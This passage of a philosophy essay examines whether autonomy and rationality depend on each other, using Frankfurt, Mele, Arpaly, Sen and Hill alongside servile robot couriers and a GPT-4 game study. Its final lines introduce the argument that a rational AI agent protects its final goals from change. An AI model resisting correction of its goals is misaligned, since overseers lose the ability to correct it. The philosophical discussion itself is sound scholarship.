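The best-known theory of this kind comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 paper that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. In Frankfurt's terms, a person's will is the desire that leads them to act, and someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition.

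A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, but not want the craving to make him take drugs.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical condition and all inevitably take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. He can truthfully say that the force moving him isn't his own, even though both desires are literally his. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would win whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely, since he wants this desire to move him. The third addict is a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. He may want the drug and also want to avoid it, but he doesn't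 care which desire wins.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers have since developed his idea into a theory of autonomy. On this theory, an agent governs itself if it acts on a desire that it wants to act on, whatever caused the desire. Frankfurt imagines that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict. The addict and the other person may then both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light.

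This is a much weaker condition than Bonifacio and colleagues' demand that an agent's interest be its own product.

### The rational wanton

The wanton addict may be very good at finding a dealer, raising the money and avoiding the police. Frankfurt says that a wanton can "possess and employ rational faculties of a high order", but the wanton never asks whether his desires are worth having. Frankfurt counts all very young children and all animals that have desires as wantons, and allows that some adults may be wantons too.

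The wanton is a better example of rationality without autonomy than the delivery robot, which may be arational. He has real beliefs and desires, and rational standards apply to him, since he would be making a mistake if he went to meet a dealer he knew was in prison. His preferences can also satisfy the axioms of decision theory. If he ranks the drug above a clear head, and a clear head above losing his job, his ranking is coherent whether or not he has any opinion about it.

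Korsgaard would probably deny that he is rational, because he never commits himself to an end. A Humean will answer that a lasting desire is enough. The example therefore won't convince a Kantian, but it shows that an instrumental theorist can, without contradiction, describe a rational agent who lacks autonomy.

The wanton isn't anyone's servant, because his craving comes from his own body. Suppose instead that a chemist secretly gave him the craving, or that his strongest desire was always to please whoever spoke to him last. He would be more useful to other people, but he wouldn't reason any worse.

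Frankfurt thinks that autonomy depends on rationality, because only a being that can reason can become critically aware of its own will. But if he is right, an agent could be rational all its life without forming any preferences about which desires should guide it, so rationality doesn't depend on autonomy and claim C is false.

### The philosopher and the dean

Frankfurt's view that the causes of a desire don't matter is hard to accept when somebody tampers with the agent's higher-order desires as well. In his introduction to the collection, Watson mentions the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from infancy to love their place in it. These citizens may have exactly the desires they want to have. Watson admits that his own theory of free action, which relies on an agent's values, faces the same problem.

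The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a more precise example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. After failing to persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Neither woman knows. Beth now works as hard as Ann does, and when she reflects on her life, she approves of it wholeheartedly.

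Beth's reasoning is sound and her values are coherent. If Ann is rational, Beth is too, because they match in every respect that normally bears on rationality. Yet many people feel that Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't. If they are right, Beth is another example of rationality without autonomy. She is in one way a better example than the wanton, because she reflects on what she wants and the wanton doesn't.

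Mele explains the difference by how the two women got their values. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values that she can't, for now, give up. Ann developed her values by using that ability. John Christman had proposed a different historical test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He asks whether the person resisted the way a desire developed, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The result counts only if nothing prevented her from reflecting and her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. The nurse passes if she wouldn't have objected to her mother's influence, while Beth fails because, before the brainwashing, she would have resisted it.

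Neither test requires goals to begin inside the agent. If the dean had taken Beth to lunch and convinced her that she was wasting her talent, her new values would have come from him, but few people would say she had lost her autonomy. Her autonomy depends on how the values reached her, so her case does not support a rule that goals from outside are never one's own.

The case may not show even this much. People may be reacting to the wrong the dean did to Beth when he destroyed the life she had chosen, and mistaking that wrong for a continuing lack of autonomy. One way to test this is to suppose that a lightning strike gave Beth the same values. If she still seems to lack autonomy, the dean's wrongdoing can't be the reason. If she seems simply to have changed, the original reaction was probably more about what the dean did than about whether Beth is autonomous now. Frankfurt's followers can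 take the second view and say that Beth is as autonomous as Ann.

Historical theorists also need to say which influences undermine an agent's reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard to do without already assuming what it means to govern oneself. Advertising, religious schooling and falling in love all change people's values partly by means other than argument. Young children have little ability to control their mental lives, so their parents can't do much to bypass that ability. The historical tests also have trouble with the servile courier, since no earlier courier existed to resist its manufacturer.

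Beth's case doesn't support claim B. Her history may make her less autonomous than Ann, but it doesn't lead her to make any mistake in reasoning that Ann avoids. Someone who called Beth irrational would have to say that she ought to distrust her values, but she has no evidence that anyone has interfered with them.

### Irrational agents who govern themselves

The opposite combination is an agent that is autonomous but irrational. Frankfurt allows for this, because he says a person may be capricious in forming second-order volitions and give no serious thought to what is at stake. For example, something a man read in a horoscope could make him want his love of gambling to rule his life.

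The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Iago's lies complicate the case, so suppose Othello is just too jealous to respond to the evidence of her innocence. He is irrational to believe in her guilt, but the killing still seems to be his own doing. His desire, judgement and action all agree, and nobody else is controlling him.

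The weak-willed smoker is a less certain example because, on Frankfurt's theory, he doesn't govern himself if he wants to act on his desire to quit but smokes anyway. Othello is a better example because he has no such conflict.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of self-government counts as autonomy. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an autonomous agent can hold any values it accepts on its own under some accounts, but under others it must be able to change its values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones.

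O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, defends a requirement of the second kind. "Orthonomy", a term from the philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, means right rule, as opposed to self-rule. In its narrow form, it requires people's desires to follow their deliberation, so that they want each thing as strongly as they value it. In its broad form, the deliberation must also respond to good reasons. Pettit and Smith came to present orthonomy as a better ideal than autonomy, but O'Shea argues that autonomy includes it.

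O'Shea begins with a weakness in Frankfurt's theory. Suppose a man wants his desire to become a missionary to guide his life. This second-order volition might be a whim, the result of muddled thinking, or a response to pressure from his religious community. It has no special authority just because it concerns another desire. If he can't assess it by reasons, he is still governed by whatever he happens to want. O'Shea concludes that governing oneself requires an ability to recognise reasons and act on them.

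Christman objects that nobody responds correctly to objective reasons all the time, so this requirement would disqualify everyone at times. It would also equate autonomy with clear thinking. His most serious objection is that it takes the self out of self-government, since the agent would have to follow standards that might have nothing to do with what it cares about.

O'Shea answers that he is describing an ideal, which people can achieve to different degrees. Achieving it takes more than clear thinking, because reasons must also shape a person's feelings and desires. As for the missing self, O'Shea distinguishes the authority of a reason, which may lie outside the agent, from the ability to recognise it, which is the agent's own. He describes recognising a reason as "an openness to the world" rather than obedience to someone else's will. For example, a courier who turns back when she sees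 a crack in a bridge is responding to the danger, not obeying anyone.

O'Shea adds that even his opponents build some rationality into freedom. John Stuart Mill thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, stopping him doesn't really infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. So for Mill, whether stopping the man infringes his liberty depends on whether the man knows the facts. Christman says that an autonomous person can't act on obviously inconsistent beliefs or desires. O'Shea infers that the two sides disagree only about how much rationality autonomy requires.

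But the amount may be important. Christman can check for inconsistency by comparing a person's attitudes with one another. An attitude could conflict with objective reasons even if she would keep it however long she reflected. In an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf, JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, learns his values from his father and grows up just as brutal, with no regrets. Wolf thinks that JoJo isn't responsible for what he does, because he can't see what is wrong with his values or correct them. Someone else might say that JoJo governs himself perfectly well and is horrible, and O'Shea's comparison with Mill doesn't refute this.

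The disagreement about Othello may arise partly because the two sides have different aims. O'Shea describes an ideal for people and institutions to aim at, while the encyclopedia discusses the minimum that makes an action the agent's own. Othello can meet that minimum and still fall far short of the ideal. Claim A, that an agent without goal autonomy has no autonomy at all, is about the minimum, so O'Shea's ideal gives it little support.

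It gives claims B and C even less support. O'Shea argues that an agent must be rational to be fully autonomous, whereas claim C says it must be autonomous to be rational. A person could accept O'Shea's argument and still hold that an agent that never chooses its goals is entirely rational in pursuing them.

Even O'Shea thinks responding to reasons isn't quite enough for autonomy. He cites a warning from the poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller, who compared a mind in which reason merely suppresses the feelings to a monarchy. Someone who forces himself through every duty despite deep anxiety may do what he should, but he is acting against a large part of himself. O'Shea therefore thinks people need education and good habits to bring their feelings into line with their reason.

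Requiring an agent to respond to reasons would not show that Beth lacks autonomy either, if the brainwashers had left her open to argument. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who write about moral responsibility, add an ownership condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent must also take responsibility, on their view, for the process that produces its actions, which includes seeing itself as an agent and as a fair target for praise and blame.

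### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In the discussion so far, the rational course has been to follow one's judgement. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly challenges this in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and his conscience tells him to turn Jim in. He sets off to do it, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds that he can't and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

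Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than he would if his soft-heartedness had defeated a bad principle by luck. During the journey, Huck has talked with Jim, seen him grieve and hope, and come to see him as a person much like himself, though he never puts this into words. His reluctance to hand Jim over is a response to Jim's humanity, which is an excellent reason not to do it. Huck is good at recognising this reason even though he is bad at moral theory.

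Someone might object that this makes Huck good but not rational. Arpaly gives a case without the moral element in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000). Emily has long believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy, because the course doesn't suit her, given what she wants and believes. She hasn't worked this out, so when she leaves, she thinks she is giving in to a foolish impulse. Arpaly argues that Emily acts more rationally in leaving than she would in staying, because her judgement that she should stay is only one of her beliefs and fits the others badly.

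This doesn't mean that people should ignore their judgement. Arpaly distinguishes advice about what to do from an account of what makes a person rational. "Do what you judge best" may be good advice, since Emily couldn't have known in advance that this impulse was better founded than her opinion. Emily is still somewhat incoherent, because she acts against what she thinks she should do, but Arpaly claims that following a bad judgement can be less rational than acting against it.

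If that is right, endorsement is a poor guide to rationality, because Huck acts more reasonably on the motive he condemns than he would on the one he approves of. It may be a poor guide to autonomy as well. Huck took his conscience from a slaveholding society, while his concern for Jim grew out of his own experience, so it seems odd to say that only the conscience is really his. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have developed a different view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the alternatives to Frankfurt's. On their view, what matters is how thoroughly a motive fits in with the rest of a person's mind. Huck's friendship with Jim may fit in better than the rules he learned as a child.

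### Whether higher-order desires have any authority

Frankfurt has to explain why an agent's second-order volitions should count as what the agent itself wants. In *Free Agency*, a 1975 paper in the same collection, Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires. Suppose the unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, but also wants his craving to win, and doesn't care which of these second-order desires prevails. They then only add to his conflicting desires. A third-order desire could favor one of them, but the same question would apply to it, so this regress, like the regress of adopted goals, needs a stopping point.

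Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He says that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A woman who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on her work has decided that no question remains about whether she wants to want this. Watson finds this reply arbitrary, because refusing to ask another question doesn't answer it. And if the commitment gives a desire its authority, then higher-order desires are unnecessary. The woman could commit herself directly to doing her work, without first considering which of her desires she would like to be strongest.

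Watson replaces higher-order desires with values. A mother may suddenly want to drown her screaming baby in the bath while seeing nothing to be said for it. She wants to do it but doesn't value doing it. Watson takes people's values to be roughly the aims and principles they would say make for a good life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. On his view, people act freely when their values determine what they do. He thinks this stops the regress because someone can reject any particular value only by relying on other values. Nobody can step back from all her values at once and still have a point of view.

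People can feel estranged from their value judgements too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't recognise herself in the act. If she keeps the child, she acts against her own judgement, but it isn't obvious that she fails to govern herself. Huck's case raises a similar problem.

Frankfurt and others have proposed different places for the regress to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frankfurt later appealed to a distinct attitude of "satisfaction", while Michael Bratman emphasises the policies by which people organise their lives. Policies make an agent more than a series of passing moods, but a person can also freely break a policy. The encyclopedia also discusses whether the regress could end with the desire to govern oneself, since no agent could reject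 that desire. But if this desire lies behind everything an agent does, it will be present even when the agent fails to govern itself, so it can't explain the difference between governing oneself and failing to.

None of these proposals is secure, so the endorsement view has no agreed account of what endorsement is. This affects which agents count as autonomous much more than it affects whether an agent can have autonomy without rationality, or the reverse. The table shows whether each account allows the cases as real examples of one without the other. Here, "rational" describes someone who reasons well from the beliefs and aims they have.

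| Case | What it seems to show | Frankfurt and Watson | Christman and Mele | O'Shea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wanton who plans well | Rational, not autonomous | Accept | Accept, if he can't assess his motives | Accepts, though the wanton ignores reasons about ends |
| Beth after the brainwashing | Rational, not autonomous | Reject, because she is autonomous | Accept | Depends on whether she can still respond to reasons |
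| Othello, misled by his own jealousy | Autonomous, irrational | Accept | Accept only if he can still reflect properly | Accepts only a limited degree of autonomy |
| Huck, who protects Jim against his own judgement | More rational than his judgement, not autonomous | Watson accepts; Frankfurt does if Huck wants his conscience to win | Depends on how he acquired his conscience | Accepts that he falls short of full autonomy |

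## Whether it can be rational to pursue another's goal at one's own cost

The argument from agent theory depends on the premise that it is irrational to serve another's interest against one's own. Hume rejected this premise, and Korsgaard pointed out that the instrumental rule doesn't support it. But neither objection explains what someone is doing when she knowingly accepts a loss to advance another person's goal, or why it might make sense. Much of the later debate responds to the economist Amartya Sen.

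### Sympathy and commitment

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) attacked the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do. The philosopher Ann Cudd explains in *Commitment as Motivation* that Sen distinguishes two ways of acting for others. People who act from sympathy do so because another person's condition affects their own welfare, while people who act from commitment do so for the sake of something such as a principle, a promise or a group's norm, and not directly for their own welfare.

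Suppose Ana, the courier, hears that a customer has run out of heart medicine. She is so upset that she would rather drive across town at midnight than lie awake worrying. This is sympathy, and the drive may leave her better off. A month later, the same customer runs out again. This time Ana isn't worried and would sleep well if she stayed home, but she goes because she promised to bring the medicine. This is commitment, and she loses a night's sleep with no benefit to herself.

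Cudd reports that Sen later divided the economists' idea of self-interest into three assumptions about rational people.

| Assumption | What it says about a rational person | How Ana might violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | Her welfare depends only on what she herself consumes | She feels worse because a customer is ill |
| Self-welfare goal | Her goal is to maximise her own expected welfare | She keeps a promise that costs her more than she gains |
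| Self-goal choice | She pursues her own goals, whatever they are, irrespective of other people's | She acts on somebody else's goal without making it hers |

Economists can give up the first assumption fairly easily. Pauer-Studer (2007), in *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason*, says that Sen especially criticizes the ideas that a rational person aims only at her own welfare and that her reasons depend only on her own goals.

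The premise is ambiguous because an agent's "interest" can mean just its welfare or include everything it aims at. On the first reading, a rational agent must not sacrifice its welfare for others. On the second, it must only avoid acting against its own aims. Ana's second drive is irrational on the first reading but not on the second, provided that she cares more about her promise than about her sleep.

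The rule about welfare has many apparent counterexamples. Cudd lists cases in which Sen thinks people may act from commitment, including voting, telling the truth and contributing to public goods. People often do these things, but that doesn't prove that doing them is rational, since people often procrastinate too. But Sen offers a reason to think they can be rational. He distinguishes a person's well-being, which is roughly how well her life goes, from her agency, which includes forming and pursuing a conception of what is good. Fulfilling an obligation may reduce her well-being while achieving something she values, and Ana would have failed by her own values if she had stayed in bed.

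In *Rational Fools*, Sen says there is little merit in debating the "proper" definition of rationality, because his criticisms of the economists' account of behaviour don't depend on it, though he thinks it arbitrarily narrow to call only self-interested behaviour rational. The definition does matter to defenders of claim B, who conclude that a servile agent is potentially irrational. If "irrational" just means "not self-interested", that conclusion no longer identifies a fault in the agent's reasoning.

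Someone could object that commitment doesn't exist, and that Ana might keep her promise because a reputation for reliability brings her more work. Cudd replies that people sometimes feel moved by a reason outside them rather than by a desire, and that economic theory doesn't require us to explain this feeling away. The appeal to feeling is weak, because people can be wrong about their motives, as the people acting on post-hypnotic suggestions were. The second point is stronger, because an economist who already uses mental states in explanations needs evidence, and not just a preference for simplicity, before attributing a kept promise to hidden calculation rather than commitment.

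The evidence is hard to collect, because the same drive could come from either motive. In a passage of *Rational Fools* quoted by the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen accepts that researchers need introspection and discussion as well as observations of choices. They could also look for cases where the two motives would lead to different actions. If the customer were about to move abroad and nobody else knew of the promise, the drive would do nothing for Ana's reputation. If she still went, a defender of the reputation theory would have to say that she was acting from habit or had miscalculated.

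Commitment can be rational without being admirable. Sen thought people often commit themselves to a class, community or occupational group, and the group's cause may be bad. A gang member who goes to prison to protect his friends may be rational by his own standards and still do great harm.

### Acting on a goal that isn't one's own

So far, Ana could be pursuing a goal of her own, such as keeping her word. Sen also rejects self-goal choice, the assumption that a rational agent's choices serve only its own goals. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he argues that a person can follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even if those goals include concern for others. He adds that recognising other people's goals may be part of rational thought.

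The philosopher Philip Pettit (2005), in *Construing Sen on Commitment*, asks how Sen can say this. On the usual model, an agent acts because it wants something and believes the action will help bring it about. Suppose Ana carries an old man's box home but doesn't want the box to be there, doesn't want him to be pleased and has no other goal that carrying it would serve. It is hard to see why she picks it up. The *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) states the more general objection that even a strongly heteronomous agent can't pursue other people's goals without making them its own.

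According to Cudd, Pettit distinguishes commitments that modify an agent's goals from commitments that displace them. If the old man's need leads Ana to want the box at his house, her goals have changed, and the usual model can explain what she does. The difficult case is the one in which his goal guides her but remains only his. Cudd sees a dilemma here, because carrying the box isn't an expression of Ana's agency if the motive is external to her, and her own goals haven't been displaced if it is internal.

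Pettit suggests, more charitably, that Sen may assume the usual model allows an agent to deliberate only from standing goals that form an integrated system. Commitment in Sen's sense would then mean forming a new goal, perhaps for one occasion, that gives priority to another person's good. Ana might see the old man, form the goal of getting his box home, and have no further interest in his furniture once she has done it.

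On this interpretation, Pettit's reply is awkward for agent theory as well as for Sen. Ana's new goal serves none of her earlier goals, so she fails Conte and colleagues' 1998 test, but her reasoning is not obviously defective.

Sen later gave a harder example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). An airline passenger is enjoying the sunshine at a window seat when her neighbour asks her to lower the blind so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is a silly waste of time and doesn't want to help him play it. She lowers the blind anyway, not because she has adopted his goal, but because she thinks it reasonable to let him pursue his own ends.

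Pettit's supporters could say that she does have a goal, which is to be considerate. But if she were trying to produce considerateness, she might go round the cabin asking who else wanted a blind lowered. She doesn't, because she treats his request as a limit on what she may do while pursuing her own ends. Grietzer's honest agent behaves somewhat similarly when it refuses to tell a lie that would produce more honesty later.

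Decision theorists can represent such a limit as if it were a goal. Suppose the passenger gives sunshine a score of 5 and shade a score of 2, and her rule forbids refusing a reasonable request. She lowers the blind and gets 2. If we instead drop the rule and subtract 10 for refusing, keeping the blind up scores −5, so she still lowers it.

The calculation supports Pettit's view less than it seems to. If an agent's "own goal" is whatever a utility function can represent, then every agent with coherent preferences acts on its own goals, even the most servile robot. Self-goal choice would then be true but useless for criticising anyone. If a goal has to be something the agent is trying to bring about, the passenger seems to be an exception to self-goal choice.

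Sen's mango example, which Cudd describes, shows how following a rule of this kind can look incoherent. A guest who prefers mangoes takes one when the basket holds several, but takes an apple when only one mango is left, because taking the last one would be greedy. An observer who records only the kind of fruit will conclude that she prefers mangoes to apples and apples to mangoes. This appears to break the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who prefers x to y must not choose y when x is also available. The observer has left out whether she would deprive somebody else of a mango, which matters to her choice.

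Hans Bernhard Schmid's *Beyond Self-Goal Choice* (2005) defends Sen in another way. In a later version of the argument (2009), Schmid says that Sen's claim is true in a straightforward sense once we consider collective goals. Suppose Ana and her neighbour Ben carry a piano upstairs together. Schmid would say that they share a single goal, which isn't made up of two individual goals. Ana can therefore act on a goal that is neither simply her own nor simply Ben's.

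Pettit could answer that Ana still has an individual goal, whose content is that *they* carry the piano. This answer is hard to rule out. If Ben walks off halfway up, Ana may feel that he owes her an explanation. This suggests a joint undertaking, but he might owe her the explanation just because he broke a promise. Castelfranchi does not need irreducible collective goals, because in his account of strict cooperation each person adopts the other's goal for personal advantage.

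Even if Schmid is right, his defence does little to show that it is rational to serve a goal one doesn't share. When Ana and Ben share a goal, it is partly Ana's, so she isn't just serving Ben. The courier wears herself out for the depot, but its success means nothing to her, so she has no share in its goal.

Cudd's own solution to the dilemma is what she calls tacit commitment, which regulates a person's behaviour without becoming conscious or explicit. For example, Ana may lower her voice in a hospital ward without forming the goal of being quiet or thinking about the patients. The norm works through her own dispositions, so nobody is controlling her like a puppet, but it isn't one of the goals she weighs against others.

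This is a plausible account of how people follow many social norms, but a weaker defence of their rationality, because people can't easily assess a commitment they haven't noticed. Cudd herself mentions oppressed people who come to believe they deserve to be second-class citizens. Whether that belief is irrational depends partly on their evidence, much of which their oppressors may have controlled.

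The premise therefore faces a problem on either reading of "interest". If "interest" means welfare, the premise wrongly implies that Ana is irrational to keep her promise. If it means everything an agent aims at, the premise is much more plausible, but most people who serve others don't violate it, because they want to help or accept a rule that requires them to. The clearest example of an agent that does violate it is the robot that ranks recharging above one more delivery but sets off on the delivery anyway.

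### Two servants in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows that servants don't always do worse than agents who look after themselves, though defenders of the premise might say they do. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Ana's points first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
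|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ana wants as many points as possible for herself, she defects. Defecting gets her 5 points instead of 3 if Ben cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben can reason the same way, so two self-interested players get 1 point each.

Now suppose that each wants only the other to have as many points as possible. If Ben cooperates, Ana can give him 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. If he defects, she can give him 5 or 1. So she cooperates either way. Ben does the same, and they get 3 each, which is more than each of the self-interested pair gets.

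If Ana is a servant and Ben is not, she cooperates and he defects, so she gets 0 and he gets 5. She would have gotten 1 by defecting.

The example proves that two servants can end up better off, by the standard of their own welfare, than two egoists, but not that Ana benefits from serving Ben. She gets 3 because Ben serves her, and she would have had 5 if she had exploited him. A defender of the premise can therefore say that both servants chose badly and were lucky in their partners.

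Whether Ana and Ben chose badly depends on what the points measure. If the points measure only welfare, they don't determine what Ana ought to want. She wants Ben to have as many points as possible, so cooperating is the best means to her end, and defecting would be irrational by the instrumental standard. Anyone who calls her irrational for cooperating has to say that she should have cared more about her own points, which is a judgement about her ends.

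Two servants don't always do better than two egoists, either. Suppose each courier can do her usual round, which earns her 3 points, or the other's round, which earns the other only 1 because she doesn't know the streets. Two egoists do their own rounds and get 3 points each, while two servants swap rounds and get 1 each. The servants also fail by their own standard, since each wants the other to get as many points as possible, and both would have got more if neither had tried to help.

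In what Castelfranchi calls exchange, one party can exploit the other by taking what it wants and leaving. In strict cooperation, cheating defeats the cheater's own goal. If Ben lets go of the piano, he won't get it upstairs. The prisoner's dilemma is more like an exchange, because Ben does best when Ana helps him and he gives nothing back.

### Simulations of helpful and selfish agents

In the 1990s and early 2000s, computer scientists, including Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo, used simulations to study groups that mixed helpful, selfish and exploiting agents. Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo looked at how helpfulness fares when some agents take advantage of it. In 1997, Jennings and Campos proposed a principle of social rationality under which a member of a responsible society may choose an action whose joint benefit exceeds its joint loss. Hogg and Jennings later studied agents that balance their own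 benefit against others'.

Suppose the members of a large mixed group play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. A proportion h of them are servants, and the rest are egoists. On average, each servant gets 3h points and each egoist gets 5h + (1 − h), or 1 + 4h. If half the group are servants, servants average 1.5 points and egoists 3. The whole group averages 2.25, compared with 1 in a group made up only of egoists. Adding servants always raises the group's average, but egoists do better than servants in any mixed group.

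A designer who owns every agent may care only about the group's average, and so have good reason to build agents that serve others. But this doesn't settle whether a single agent should go on serving. Jennings and Campos's principle permits an agent to let others exploit it indefinitely. Each time Ana cooperates and Ben defects, she loses 1 point and he gains 4, so the joint benefit exceeds the joint loss.

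Giving some weight to each side doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose Ana gives Ben's points a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w. If Ben cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5(1 − w), so she cooperates when w is above 0.4. If Ben defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates when w is above 0.2. With a weight of 0.3, she therefore defects if Ben cooperates and cooperates if he defects. This seemingly perverse result follows from the payoffs, because she loses 1 point to give a defector 4 but loses 2 to give a cooperator only 3.

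An agent can protect itself better if it meets the same partner repeatedly. Suppose Ana and Ben play a ten-round game, and Ana cooperates until Ben defects, then defects for the remaining rounds. If Ben follows the same policy, they get 30 points each. If he always defects, she gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Her total of 9 is only one point less than if she had always defected, whereas an unconditional servant would get nothing.

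Akata and colleagues reported this kind of unforgiving behaviour in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, a recent successor to the earlier simulations. GPT-4, a 2023 language model, kept defecting in repeated prisoner's dilemmas after its partner had defected once. A model may behave like this without having goals of its own, and the same policy would suit an egoist who cooperates only because he expects to benefit. The results therefore can't settle whether unconditional service is rational.

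De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, propose agents that need not be egoists and could act as "companions rather than servants". They borrow a model from family therapy that describes how one party's wishes change after hearing another's. Every option belongs to one of four groups: those wanted by both parties, by only the first, by only the second, or by neither. The first party's new wishes may include or exclude each group, which gives 2⁴, or sixteen, possible styles.

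In their example, Fred wants to play cards or watch a film, and Barney wants to watch a film or have tea in the garden. If Fred is an "acceptor of the other's world", he ends up wanting a film or tea, as Barney does. If he is a "pseudoaltruist", he gives up everything he wanted, including the film, and accepts tea or going out. Barney would have liked the film too, so he gains nothing when Fred gives it up.

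The comparison shows the difference between serving someone and denying oneself. Fred the acceptor may be rational if he wants Barney to have what Barney wants. Fred the pseudoaltruist is harder to defend that way, because he rules out something that would have pleased them both. De Giacomo and Lespérance intend the model to describe how people change their goals, not to set a standard of rationality, so they don't count either Fred as irrational just for his style.

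### People who defer in everything

Ana's sacrifices are occasional. The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a more extreme case in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). A deferential wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form her own interests and values, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She is happy, but she doesn't defer in order to be happy or to get him to defer to her in other matters.

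Hill criticizes the wife's attitude on moral grounds. He thinks she fails to understand or properly value her own moral rights, including her equal standing with her husband. Hill wouldn't call someone servile for putting another person first if she fully appreciated her own rights and had a good reason to give way.

She need not be irrational by the instrumental standard. If she ranks her husband's wishes above her own in every case, her preferences can be as coherent as his. The argument from agent theory doesn't clearly apply to her either, since her service can't defeat a wish she never formed. Her welfare may suffer, but this shows that she is irrational only if we accept the rule about welfare that Ana's promise put in doubt.

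The wife also presents a difficulty for the endorsement view, because she may reflect on her deference and approve of it wholeheartedly. On Frankfurt's theory, she then governs herself, although she seems to have handed her life over to someone else. Some deferential people may not secretly want anything different, so insisting that she must may not resolve the difficulty.

In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), the philosopher Andrea Westlund proposes a test that doesn't depend on secret wishes. She thinks an autonomous person is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Suppose a friend asks the wife why she gave up her job to move. She fails the test if she can only say that her husband wanted it, and answers every further question by citing his wishes. She passes if she can explain why she thinks the family should put his career first, and takes the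 friend's objections seriously as objections to her own view.

The second wife may defer just as often as the first and may never change her mind. Westlund's test is whether a person holds herself responsible for obeying, so it doesn't require her to value independence, and it doesn't disqualify a nun or a soldier merely for obeying. It fits the contrast between Ana and the servile courier better than the 1998 definition did. Both want someone else's wishes to be fulfilled, but Ana could consider the suggestion that the old man was taking advantage of her, whereas a courier couldn't consider such a suggestion about the depot if the depot's wishes settled every question, including whether to serve it.

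A test based on answering challenges might seem to favour people who argue well. A shy woman could have thought carefully about her marriage and still say nothing when a confident friend questions her, and she might reasonably think it is none of the friend's business. Westlund can allow for this if the test concerns a disposition to take criticism seriously, which a person may show in private thought or with someone she trusts. That makes the test fairer but harder to apply, because the woman's silence could mean that she has no answer or that she has one and doesn't want to give it.

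Huckleberry Finn is a problem for a more demanding version of the test, on which autonomy requires a good defence of one's action. Huck had a good reason for protecting Jim and was responding to it, but he couldn't have stated it. If someone had challenged him, he would have agreed that he had done wrong. On this version, he lacks autonomy at the moment when he seems most independent of the society that raised him. He may pass a version that requires only that he take the challenge to heart, since he worries a great deal about doing wrong.

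The first wife could fail the test and still be rational. She may correctly work out what her husband wants and how to provide it. Her closed mind becomes a rational fault if it stops her from noticing evidence that bears on her aims. Suppose she defers because she thinks it makes her husband happy, and the friend points out that he has become lonely and bored since she stopped disagreeing with him. If she refuses to consider this, she may go on defeating her own purpose. A man who chose his own career makes the same error if he won't hear that it is making him miserable, so the fault doesn't depend on getting the goal from someone else.

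## Whether a rational agent should change the goals it was given

The man who won't hear that his career is making him miserable presumably chose it to live well, so he is refusing to reconsider a means. Claim C, that an agent must at some stage form its own preferences to be rational, is about ends. Bonifacio and colleagues support it with an economic model in which an agent does better by changing what it wants than by continuing to pursue its original goal. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued almost the opposite, that a rational agent will normally protect its final goals from change.

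### Preferences that follow past investments

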